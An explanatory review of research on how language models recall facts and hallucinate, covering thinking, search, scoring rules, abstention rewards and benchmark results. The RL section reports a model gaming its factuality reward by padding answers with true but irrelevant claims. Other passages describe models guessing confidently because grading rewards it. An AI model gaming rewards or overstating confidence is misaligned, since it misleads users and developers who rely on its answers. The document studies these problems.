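In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which part of thinking helps models answer factual questions. They used three models whose thinking can be switched off (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) to sample 100 answers to each of 2,000 short factual questions with and without thinking. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected version of SimpleQA, and half from EntityQuestions, which uses simple templates.

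Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and its lead over direct answering often grew with more samples, whereas the lead of RL-trained models shrank. Thinking therefore seems to help models reach some answers that they almost never give directly. But 100 different trains of thought may also produce more lucky guesses.

A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so any text before the answer adds computation, whatever its content. To isolate this effect, one experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, so the benefit did not come only from switching on the thinking mode.

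In another part of the study, the model scored 27.9% and 56.9% with its real thinking, so filler text seems to produce most of the gain on a single attempt. No amount of filler matched real thinking in pass@k, and on SimpleQA-Verified the benefit of filler declined beyond about 2,000 tokens.

To test the content of the thinking separately, Gekhman and colleagues listed the facts the model had mentioned while thinking. They deleted any that restated the question or revealed the answer, then gave the model the remaining list with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better than with filler of similar length. When they left thinking mode on and replaced the model's thinking with the list, the model did as well on EntityQuestions as it did with full thinking, using far less text.

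For example, Gemini-2.5-Flash correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after reading a list of the first nine, but named the seventh after reading filler text. The list may have reminded the model of the tenth king, but it also ruled out nine wrong answers. Other lists could still include the right name, because the researchers removed only statements that tied it to the question. Related facts help, but some of the improvement may come from narrowing down the options, as with WikiProfile's passages.

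### What if the intermediate facts are false?

Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each sample. The table shows how often the final answer was right.

| Facts in the thinking | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions probably account for much of this difference, since they produce both false facts and wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared samples for the same question. They fitted a line that predicts the success rate with false facts from the rate without them, and took a slope below 1 as a sign of harm. The slope was 0.84 on one set and 0.86 on the other. This is weak evidence, because a rate could come from as few as ten samples, and random error in the rate without false facts lowers the slope even if false facts do no harm.

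Keeping only thinking traces that contained facts and no factual errors would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. However, a developer would need search to check those facts, and could use it to find the answer instead. A developer could also train the model to think better. Ma and Hewitt found that models do not, by default, think in the way that best helps them recall facts, and that RL can improve this, although RL can also fix false claims in the weights.

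### When does thinking produce more wrong answers?

Thinking can change both what a model recalls and how often it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) compared models with thinking off or at its minimum to the same models with a modest amount of thinking. The table below gives the results on 800 SimpleQA questions, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

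| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on | Right among attempted, off | Right among attempted, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% | 41.4% | 24.5% | 14.9% | 45% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% | 22.1% | 82.4% | 40.6% | 15% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 22.4% | 29.1% | 48.1% | 30% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 25.9% | 37.5% | 46.3% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% | 3.3% | 77.1% | 30.0% | 5% | 10% |

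Thinking doubled GPT-5's accuracy and reduced its errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave more right answers, but it attempted far more questions, and its attempts were hardly more likely to be right. Qwen3-8B made fewer errors only because it abstained more. (Claude received different prompts in the two settings, so its result is less certain.)

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models and found that, once a model was thinking, longer thinking brought few consistent gains in accuracy and often increased errors. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's error rate rose by more than 15 points as its thinking grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, it rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions the model had previously declined to answer. In one case, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a man had "maybe" received an award in 2005, then invented supporting details and ended up "fairly sure"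 of the wrong year.

Zhao and colleagues also show why thinking cannot replace a missing fact. For a given question, let A be the correct answer, R the model's final answer and θ its weights. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; θ),

where I(A; R) is the number of bits of information that R provides about A. Thinking only processes what the weights contain, so it cannot increase this information. If all m possible answers are equally likely, the chance of not giving the right one is at least

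1 − (I(A; θ) + 1) / log₂ m.

A birthday has 365 options, so log₂ m is about 8.5. If the weights contain 4 bits about it, the model must fail at least 41% of the time, however long it thinks. If they contain all 8.5 bits, the formula sets no minimum failure rate, so thinking could repair a recall failure. The formula assumes that the fact can't be inferred from other facts, which is too strict for many real questions. Such inferences may explain how thinking recovered some of the unencoded facts in WikiProfile.

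Thinking also takes time and computation. GPT-5 wrote an average of 477 tokens of thinking per SimpleQA question even at its low setting. In the leading models, Calderon and colleagues found that only 10–20% of facts were accessible with thinking but not without it, so thinking about every question wastes most of the effort. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how to decide when a model should think. A model could think only when its first answer has a low probability, but this would miss the confident errors that become more common after post-training.

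### Search in place of storage

Facts that change after training ends are a good test of search, because the weights cannot contain the new values. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) collected 225 such facts, including footballers' new clubs and companies' latest revenues. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small commercial model from OpenAI, answered 23% of open questions correctly without search and about 92% with it.

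The researchers also asked Luna and six open-model configurations whether claims were true. Search raised their accuracy from 46–58% to 77–94%. These figures understate the benefit because they exclude abstentions, which were more common without search.

Search helps less when the evidence is hard to find or interpret. On a deliberately difficult question set in *SealQA* (2025), search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy only from 15.0% to 20.5% and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's from 13.8% to 11.8%. On BrowseComp-Plus, whose questions combine several obscure clues, Zhao and colleagues found that more thinking raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% when it could search. Without search, nearly 20 times as much thinking left accuracy unchanged and raised the share of wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

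### Errors that remain when search finds the right page

A search engine may list the right page without the model reading it. In one test, five months after Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as PayPal's chief executive, Luna confirmed that Chriss still held the job. It had received 18 search results and opened none. Across models, Walters and colleagues found outdated answers in 6.4% of cases when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened.

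One test presented models with about 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs to find out whether reading the page would have helped. The table shows how often each model endorsed the claims.

| Evidence available | gemma-4-31b | gpt-oss-20b | qwen3-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Search results, with pages to open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |
| Right page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |

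Putting the page in the prompt removed almost all the errors for the first two models, but Qwen3-8b still made eight. With search results, Qwen3-8b endorsed far more outdated claims than with no evidence. Old snippets may have led it to accept claims it would otherwise have rejected or declined to judge.

A wrong answer earlier in the conversation can also outweigh the evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) gave models passages containing the right answer, but sometimes first inserted a wrong answer that the same model had given without evidence. The accuracy of Nemotron, an open 30-billion-parameter model, fell by 16.1 points when the wrong answer appeared as a confident earlier reply, and by 32.9 points when the user insisted on it.

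Finding more documents may therefore do little to improve accuracy. When Pagadala and colleagues returned 20 results per search instead of five, the share of relevant documents their two search agents found rose by 8.6 points, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from −5 to 6. In a smaller experiment, they gave Nemotron the decisive passage and let it keep searching. It used up its search allowance without answering in 19 of 51 runs.

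Whether errors come mostly from searching for evidence or from reading it depends on the document collection. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a fact-checking system using a preselected collection made 62 errors on claims with available evidence, and it had retrieved all the reference evidence in 56 of those cases. With the full collection, it made 90 errors but had retrieved all the reference evidence in only 20, so finding the documents was the larger problem.

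### Which methods add information?

Search and thinking are two of many ways to change a model's answers without retraining. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews 116 works and groups the methods by what they change. The table adds thinking and shows which kind of failure each method could repair in principle.

| Method | What it changes | Adds facts from outside? | Could repair |
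|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Text in the prompt | Yes | Encoding and recall failures |
| Revision using search | Claims in a draft | Yes | Encoding and recall failures |
| Self-checking | Claims in a draft | No | Recall failures |
| Thinking | Text before the answer | No | Recall failures |
| Contrastive decoding | Token probabilities | No | Recall failures |
| Activation steering | Hidden states | No | Recall failures |
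| Abstention rules | Whether to answer | No | Neither, but can prevent errors |

Contrastive decoding compares two sets of predictions and favours tokens that gain probability between them. In its basic form, each candidate token w receives the score

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w),

where p₊ is the preferred prediction, p₋ is the prediction used for comparison, and a and b are weights. A method called DoLa takes p₊ from the model's last layer and p₋ from an earlier one. In the invented Boardwalk example, the last layer gives the wrong band 35% and Oasis 20%. Suppose that the earlier layer gave them 30% and 2%. With both weights at 1 and natural logarithms, Oasis scores log(20/2) ≈ 2.3 and the wrong band log(35/30) ≈ 0.15, so Oasis wins. But a wrong answer can also gain probability from layer to layer, in which case the same method promotes an error.

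DoLa can make a model's answers more informative but less often true. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it raised the share of LLaMA-33B's answers that were both true and informative from 31.7% to 49.1%. The share that were true, whether or not they were informative, fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, so the improvement came from more informative answers. Activation steering, which shifts hidden states in a direction associated with truthful answers, raised the same combined score from 30.5% to 42.3% in LLaMA-7B but made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. TruthfulQA does not test recall of rare facts, so these results do not show whether either method can recover the ones a model has stored.

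### When is retraining still worth its cost?

Search usually takes fewer resources than retraining to fix an encoding failure, if a reliable document exists and the system can find it. Even after long extra training, WikiExpert answered a far smaller share of SimpleQA questions correctly than its base model did with the right Wikipedia page in the prompt. The two tests used different selections of questions, and a real search would not always find the page, but the gap is large. Search is also better for facts that change often, since the model would otherwise need retraining after every change.

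Storing a fact in the model is more useful when the model has to use it without looking it up. Calderon and colleagues cite fluency, speed and the ability to combine facts across contexts as advantages. A long answer may mention dozens of facts, and searching for each one would be slow. A model run offline may have no search engine. In these cases, a developer may reasonably pay for varied training text about a stable subject that comes up often.

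Thinking is a sensible first choice for recall failures because it needs no training and leaves the weights unchanged. RL may become cheaper as use grows, because the developer pays for it once but pays for thinking on every question. The developer would still have to check that RL lets the model recall the particular facts users ask about without needing to think first, and that it doesn't make the model more confident in its other errors.

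Putting the full page in the prompt stopped gemma-4-31b from endorsing any of the outdated sports claims, so a developer should try that before changing the weights. The errors qwen3-8b made with the page in its prompt might call for post-training, but that training would have to teach it to use evidence, because retraining on facts is the wrong fix for a model that has the right page and doesn't use it.

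## Have models become more reliable by knowing more or by guessing less?

A model can also become more reliable without storing or recalling more facts, by declining questions it would have answered wrongly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro seems to have improved in this way. It answered 55% of the questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, while its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, answered 56% correctly, but Artificial Analysis' figures imply that wrong answers fell from about 40% of all questions to 22%. Other models have improved mainly by answering more questions correctly.

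### Why would a model trained on true text make things up?

The best-known explanation comes from OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three co-authors. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Suppose a model's training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, with famous people appearing many times and others only once. Someone then asks the model about a person drawn from the same mixture. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the probability that the text never gave this person's birthday is about equal to the share of the statements that are about people who appear exactly once. If that share is 20%, roughly 20% of the questions will be about birthdays the model has never seen. It can't work these out from other people's birthdays, so it can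 only guess, and a guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

Kalai and colleagues write that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The share of facts that appear once indicates how many facts the text left out. The model may well memorise the facts that appear once, so they aren't necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The formal result is a lower bound on the base model's error rate, which holds with a probability of at least 99%:

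error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of once-seen facts, E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. With s = 0.2, δ = 0 and 100 million statements, the bound is 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 18%. With one million statements, the third term is larger, so the bound drops to about 8%.

The term δ explains why the model guesses instead of replying "I don't know". It is defined over the responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E, and it is the difference between how often the model produces one of these responses and how often one occurs in the training distribution. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but if the training text gives a date 90% of the time, the model's δ is 0.9 and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero,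 because as long as the two frequencies differ, scaling the probabilities of these responses up or down would lower the loss. A base model trained on text that states birthdays will therefore state them too, even for people whose birthdays it has never seen.

The bound rests on strong assumptions. The facts must follow no pattern, the text must be free of errors and state each fact in one fixed way, and the questions must come from the same distribution as the text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text contains mistakes or words a fact in several ways. Patterns reduce errors because they sometimes let a model guess a fact it never saw. For example, it may be able to guess a person's nationality from their surname.

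They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate barely above s. Such a model would have to answer correctly about nearly everything in its training text, so the only errors the bound makes unavoidable are encoding failures. The argument about unseen facts therefore does not explain most of GPT-5's errors on WikiProfile, which concerned facts the model had stored.

The birthday result is a special case of a relation between a model's error rates when writing statements and when judging them. Suppose someone uses the base model to sort a mixture of half true statements and half random errors, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If this method misjudges a share e of the statements, the model's error rate when writing statements is at least 2e, minus small corrections. On unseen birthdays the method does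 no better than chance, so e is ½ and the model is wrong almost every time. The same reasoning applies to errors that missing facts don't cause. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted letters reliably by spelling the word out.

### What does a wrong answer cost?

The bound applies to base models, so post-training could remove the guesses. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and replies "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how people grade them. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring.

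They propose that each question state a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then scores on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. The table works this out for an answer the model is 60% sure of.

| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score if it answers | Better choice |
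|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 | answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 | answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | abstain |

Kalai and colleagues give the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but their formula gives 3. The index in *AA-Omniscience* subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so it corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Its prompt tells models to answer only if they are confident but doesn't state the threshold.

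Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the confidence threshold because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A model cautious enough for a medical question would be too cautious for a pub quiz. If the threshold is stated, one model can do well at every threshold, and a tester can check whether its errors fall as the threshold rises. Kalai and colleagues also want mainstream tests to state thresholds, since a developer can ignore a separate hallucination test.

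### Does grading explain the guessing?

The survey of benchmarks shows what public tests reward, which may differ from what developers reward in training. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, even though most benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. Developers can evidently reduce guessing before leaderboards change. They may still be reluctant to do so if it lowers their models' rankings, but Kalai and colleagues don't measure how strong this pressure is.

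Another objection concerns the meaning of "fact". *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines the earlier work by Kalai and Vempala on which the argument builds. In that framework, a fact is anything that the distribution of documents contains, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Neither version models a corpus in which true and false claims conflict.

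Rewarding abstention also makes models that rarely answer look good. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the AA-Omniscience index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original comparison. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the benchmark, 1%. With only a billion parameters, it can hardly have known most of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

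The scoring rule also helps only if the model's confidence tends to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Post-trained models often give wrong answers with high confidence, as the comparison with their base models showed. A model with 95% confidence in a wrong answer will give it at any threshold below 95%.

Artificial Analysis has partly adopted the reform. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience now makes up 10% of the company's general Intelligence Index, and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, makes up another 5%. But the hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all questions the model did not get right, so turning an abstention into a right answer raises the rate. For a model with 68% right and 22% wrong, such a change does not improve the combined score, because the higher hallucination rate cancels the higher accuracy.

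### Training for fewer false claims in long answers

A biography can contain fifty claims, so marking the whole answer as right, wrong or abstained is of little use. Researchers first tried to make such answers more accurate with preference training. Tian and others in 2023, and FLAME in 2024, scored a model's answers with automatic checkers such as FActScore, which splits an answer into single claims and compares each with retrieved documents. They then used DPO to make the more accurate answer in each pair more probable. Tian's team took its training questions from the field it tested, while FLAME selected factual questions from an existing collection of prompts.

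An answer that makes one correct claim is perfectly accurate, and it is much harder to make fifty claims without a mistake. As Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, point out, training of this kind has therefore tended to make answers shorter and less detailed. They tried to prevent this with RL. Their reward for an answer with F supported claims out of T in total is

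R = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B,

where B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to the original model's answer and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ are weights. Suppose one answer makes 5 claims, all supported, and another makes 40, of which 30 are supported. On the first term alone, the short answer wins by 0.83 to 0.73. With λ = 0.1 and natural logarithms, the long one wins by 1.08 to 1.01.

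Llama 3.1 8B was trained to think before answering, first with SFT on its own most accurate answers and then with DPO or GRPO. The table gives averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. Precision is the share of claims that a web search supported, and the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Precision | Preferred |
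|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| SFT | 17.5 | – | 55.9% | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 25.7 | – | 67.8% | 37.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus detail (λ = 0.01) | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
| SFT, then GRPO for precision and preference | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |

DPO matched the best GRPO model's precision almost exactly, but the DPO model's answers were much less useful. SFT raised precision but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. The GRPO run with the best factual scores produced the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest, because the model had learned to pad them with true but largely irrelevant statements. In an early experiment, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes identified him as an immigration attorney, said it lacked details about his work, and then listed correct facts about immigration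 law.

The version Chen and colleagues recommend, in the last row, halved the unsupported claims and added about five supported ones per answer. This doesn't show that the model could recall more facts, because in a long answer it chooses what to mention and can replace a doubtful date with something it is sure of. The original model also answered without thinking, which may account for part of the difference. No person checked the claims, and a claim that a search fails to support can still be true.

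*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward aimed more directly at the loss of detail. The reward combines the accuracy of an answer's claims with how many of the relevant facts it covers. It uses a prepared checklist and a trained truthfulness model instead of a web search for each answer. The goal is to reward the language model for stating what it knows, but the designers cannot observe what it knows and have to use a substitute.

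### Paying a model to abstain

For short questions, a developer can reward abstentions more than wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For comparison, they also trained models with a right-or-wrong reward that scored abstentions −1, the same as wrong answers.

Suppose a model answers a question wrongly six times and abstains twice. Under the right-or-wrong reward, all eight responses score −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. Under the three-part reward, the abstentions score 0 instead. The mean is then −0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each abstention has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58, which trains the model to abstain.

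Suppose that one of the wrong answers had been right. The advantages become +2.12 for the right answer, +0.71 for each abstention and −0.71 for each wrong answer. Wei and colleagues say that groups with at least one right answer discourage abstention, but by their formula this happens only when right answers outnumber wrong ones. For a fact that the model produces one time in eight, the reward encourages both recalling it and abstaining. Ordinary RL corrected many errors on facts like these.

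The table shows their results without documents, as percentages averaged over four question sets.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Llama, right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama, three-part reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, no further training | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Qwen, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
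| Qwen, three-part reward | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated abstention in both models. Only the reward differed between the two versions, so this is the best evidence here for Kalai and colleagues' claim that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess. *KARL* likewise describes standard RL as making models more confident and less willing to abstain.

The three-part reward greatly reduced wrong answers but added no right ones. Accuracy fell by about 1 point for Llama and 4 for Qwen relative to the original models, and was about 6 and 10 points lower than with the right-or-wrong reward. The models did choose well when to abstain, though. If the original Llama had declined questions at random as often as the trained version did, it would have answered only about 19% correctly, compared with the trained version's 31%.

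SFT was a cruder way to teach abstention than RL. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" if none was right. After SFT on this data, Llama answered 19.9% of test questions correctly, a loss of 12 points, and 33.5% wrongly, still far more than with RL.

When the models received retrieved documents, the three-part reward raised Llama's accuracy from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. The paper's headline result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, also comes from a test with documents, so it is weak evidence about the knowledge stored in a model's weights.

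With these rewards, answering earns more on average than abstaining when the model is more than 50% sure. *TIAR* (2026) describes another method, which lets the user set a risk level t and rewards an abstention with 2t − 1. If right and wrong answers still earn +1 and −1, an answer that is right with probability p earns 2p − 1 on average, so answering is better than abstaining only if p is above t. Kalai and colleagues' penalty leads to the same decision rule. At t = 0.75, an abstention earns 0.5, while a guess with 60% confidence earns 0.2 on average.

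Training can also make a model abstain too often. If all eight responses to a question are abstentions, they earn the same reward, so GRPO gets no learning signal from that question. A model that has started to decline a whole class of questions may then keep declining even the ones it could answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) concerns this kind of collapse.

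### How released models have improved

AA-Omniscience allows a rough comparison of commercial models because its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the index from the accuracy therefore gives the percentage of wrong answers. The table does this for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which appeared in October 2026, and for earlier results on the original 6,000 questions. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly right answers. The last column is the hallucination rate as Artificial Analysis defines it.

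| Model | Questions | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | original | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | original | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | original | at most 65 | at most 21 | at least 14 | at most 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 56 | 40 | 4 | about 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | original | 55 | 22 | 23 | about 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59 | 5 | 36 | 11% |
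| Claude 4.1 Opus | original | 36 | 31 | 33 | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | original | 46 | 20 | 34 | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67 | 24 | 9 | about 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | about 69% |

Most of these figures are approximate because they combine rounded results. The hallucination rate for Claude Opus 4.7 comes from a newsletter by karozieminski, and the model's accuracy is calculated from that rate and the index.

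GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5 by knowing more, or at least by producing more of what it knew. Its share of correct answers was 18 points higher, and its wrong answers fell only because it had fewer questions left to get wrong. When it didn't have the right answer, it guessed slightly more often than GPT-5. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 an index of 20 in April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra reached 44 in September. The third-highest accuracy in September was 65%, and Astra was not in the top three, so its accuracy can be at most about 8 points higher than GPT-5.5's. At least 16 of the 24 points it gained on the index must have come from fewer wrong answers.

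Google's models also became more accurate first and then made fewer wrong guesses. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro was much more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but both had a hallucination rate of 88%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of questions attempted then fell by about 19 percentage points, while accuracy fell by only about 1 point. If Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro know much the same facts, nearly all the additional questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro declined were ones it would have got wrong.

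Anthropic's models have recently started guessing more. Claude Opus 4.7 gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than Claude 4.1 Opus. Fable 5.1, a model from a more capable class, had a share of correct answers 21 points higher than Opus 4.7's, but it also gave slightly more wrong answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights, reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less on closed-book questions than the previous Mythos model and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, although the difference was within the margin of error.

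Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, correctly answered 60.1% of Anthropic's hard factual questions, according to hugobowne's *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 41%. Mythos Preview was unsure on only 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong.

Whether Fable 5.1 or Gemini 4 Carbon is more reliable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. On the v1.1 questions, Fable 5.1 gives 9 more right answers per hundred than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Under the scoring rule above, Fable 5.1 is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 9/17, or about half, of the credit for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%. Carbon is better if the penalty is larger.

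### Pre-training scale and reasoning

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 as a step up in pre-training scale, offers an older comparison with models that had gone through RL to reason. OpenAI's launch figures for SimpleQA were:

| Model | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 62.5% | 37.1% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 47% | 44% |
| o3-mini (small, reasoning) | 15% | 80.3% |

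GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 hardly ever abstained, so GPT-4.5's entire gain came from more correct answers. It also answered more questions correctly than o1, which generates reasoning before answering. This fits the finding that larger models store more facts, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how large these models are or how their training data and post-training differed.

Chen and colleagues made a closer comparison using open models, testing two reasoning models against their non-reasoning counterparts on long answers. Both reasoning models were less precise. Precision was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ 32B and 51.4% for Qwen2.5 32B. QwQ made more supported claims than its counterpart, 27.3 per answer instead of 21.9, while R1 made fewer. The researchers suspect that precision fell because the models were trained with RL on mathematics and programming without addressing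 factual accuracy. Their own model also learned to think and became more precise, which suggests that reasoning doesn't have to reduce precision.

### Why the published scores can't settle the cause

Developers usually change several things between releases, such as the model's size, training data, post-training and how long it thinks. Thinking can raise accuracy without changing the weights, as it did for GPT-5, so a higher score doesn't prove that a new model stores more facts. Artificial Analysis (2025) suggested that Grok 4 might owe its high accuracy to its size and pre-training compute, and cited Elon Musk's statement that it had 3 trillion parameters. But Grok 4 differed from its rivals in many other ways.

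Artificial Analysis also changed the test for v1.1, removing questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so Gemini 4 Carbon's figures are not directly comparable with those of the earlier Gemini models. The company had tested the original questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough. This could disadvantage models whose knowledge gaps resemble those of the models it used.

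Accuracy depends partly on how often a model guesses. A model that attempts every question will get some right by luck, while one that often abstains will decline some it could have answered. Mythos 5.1 abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers. It may have had more knowledge, or it may only have answered questions that Mythos 5 could have answered but declined.

Testers could check whether a new model knows more or guesses less than an old one by asking both the same questions twice, first telling them to answer only if confident and then telling them always to give their best guess. If the two models are equally accurate when they must answer, the new one has only become better at declining. If the new one is still more accurate, it has stored or recalled more, and WikiProfile's completion tasks on the same facts could show which.
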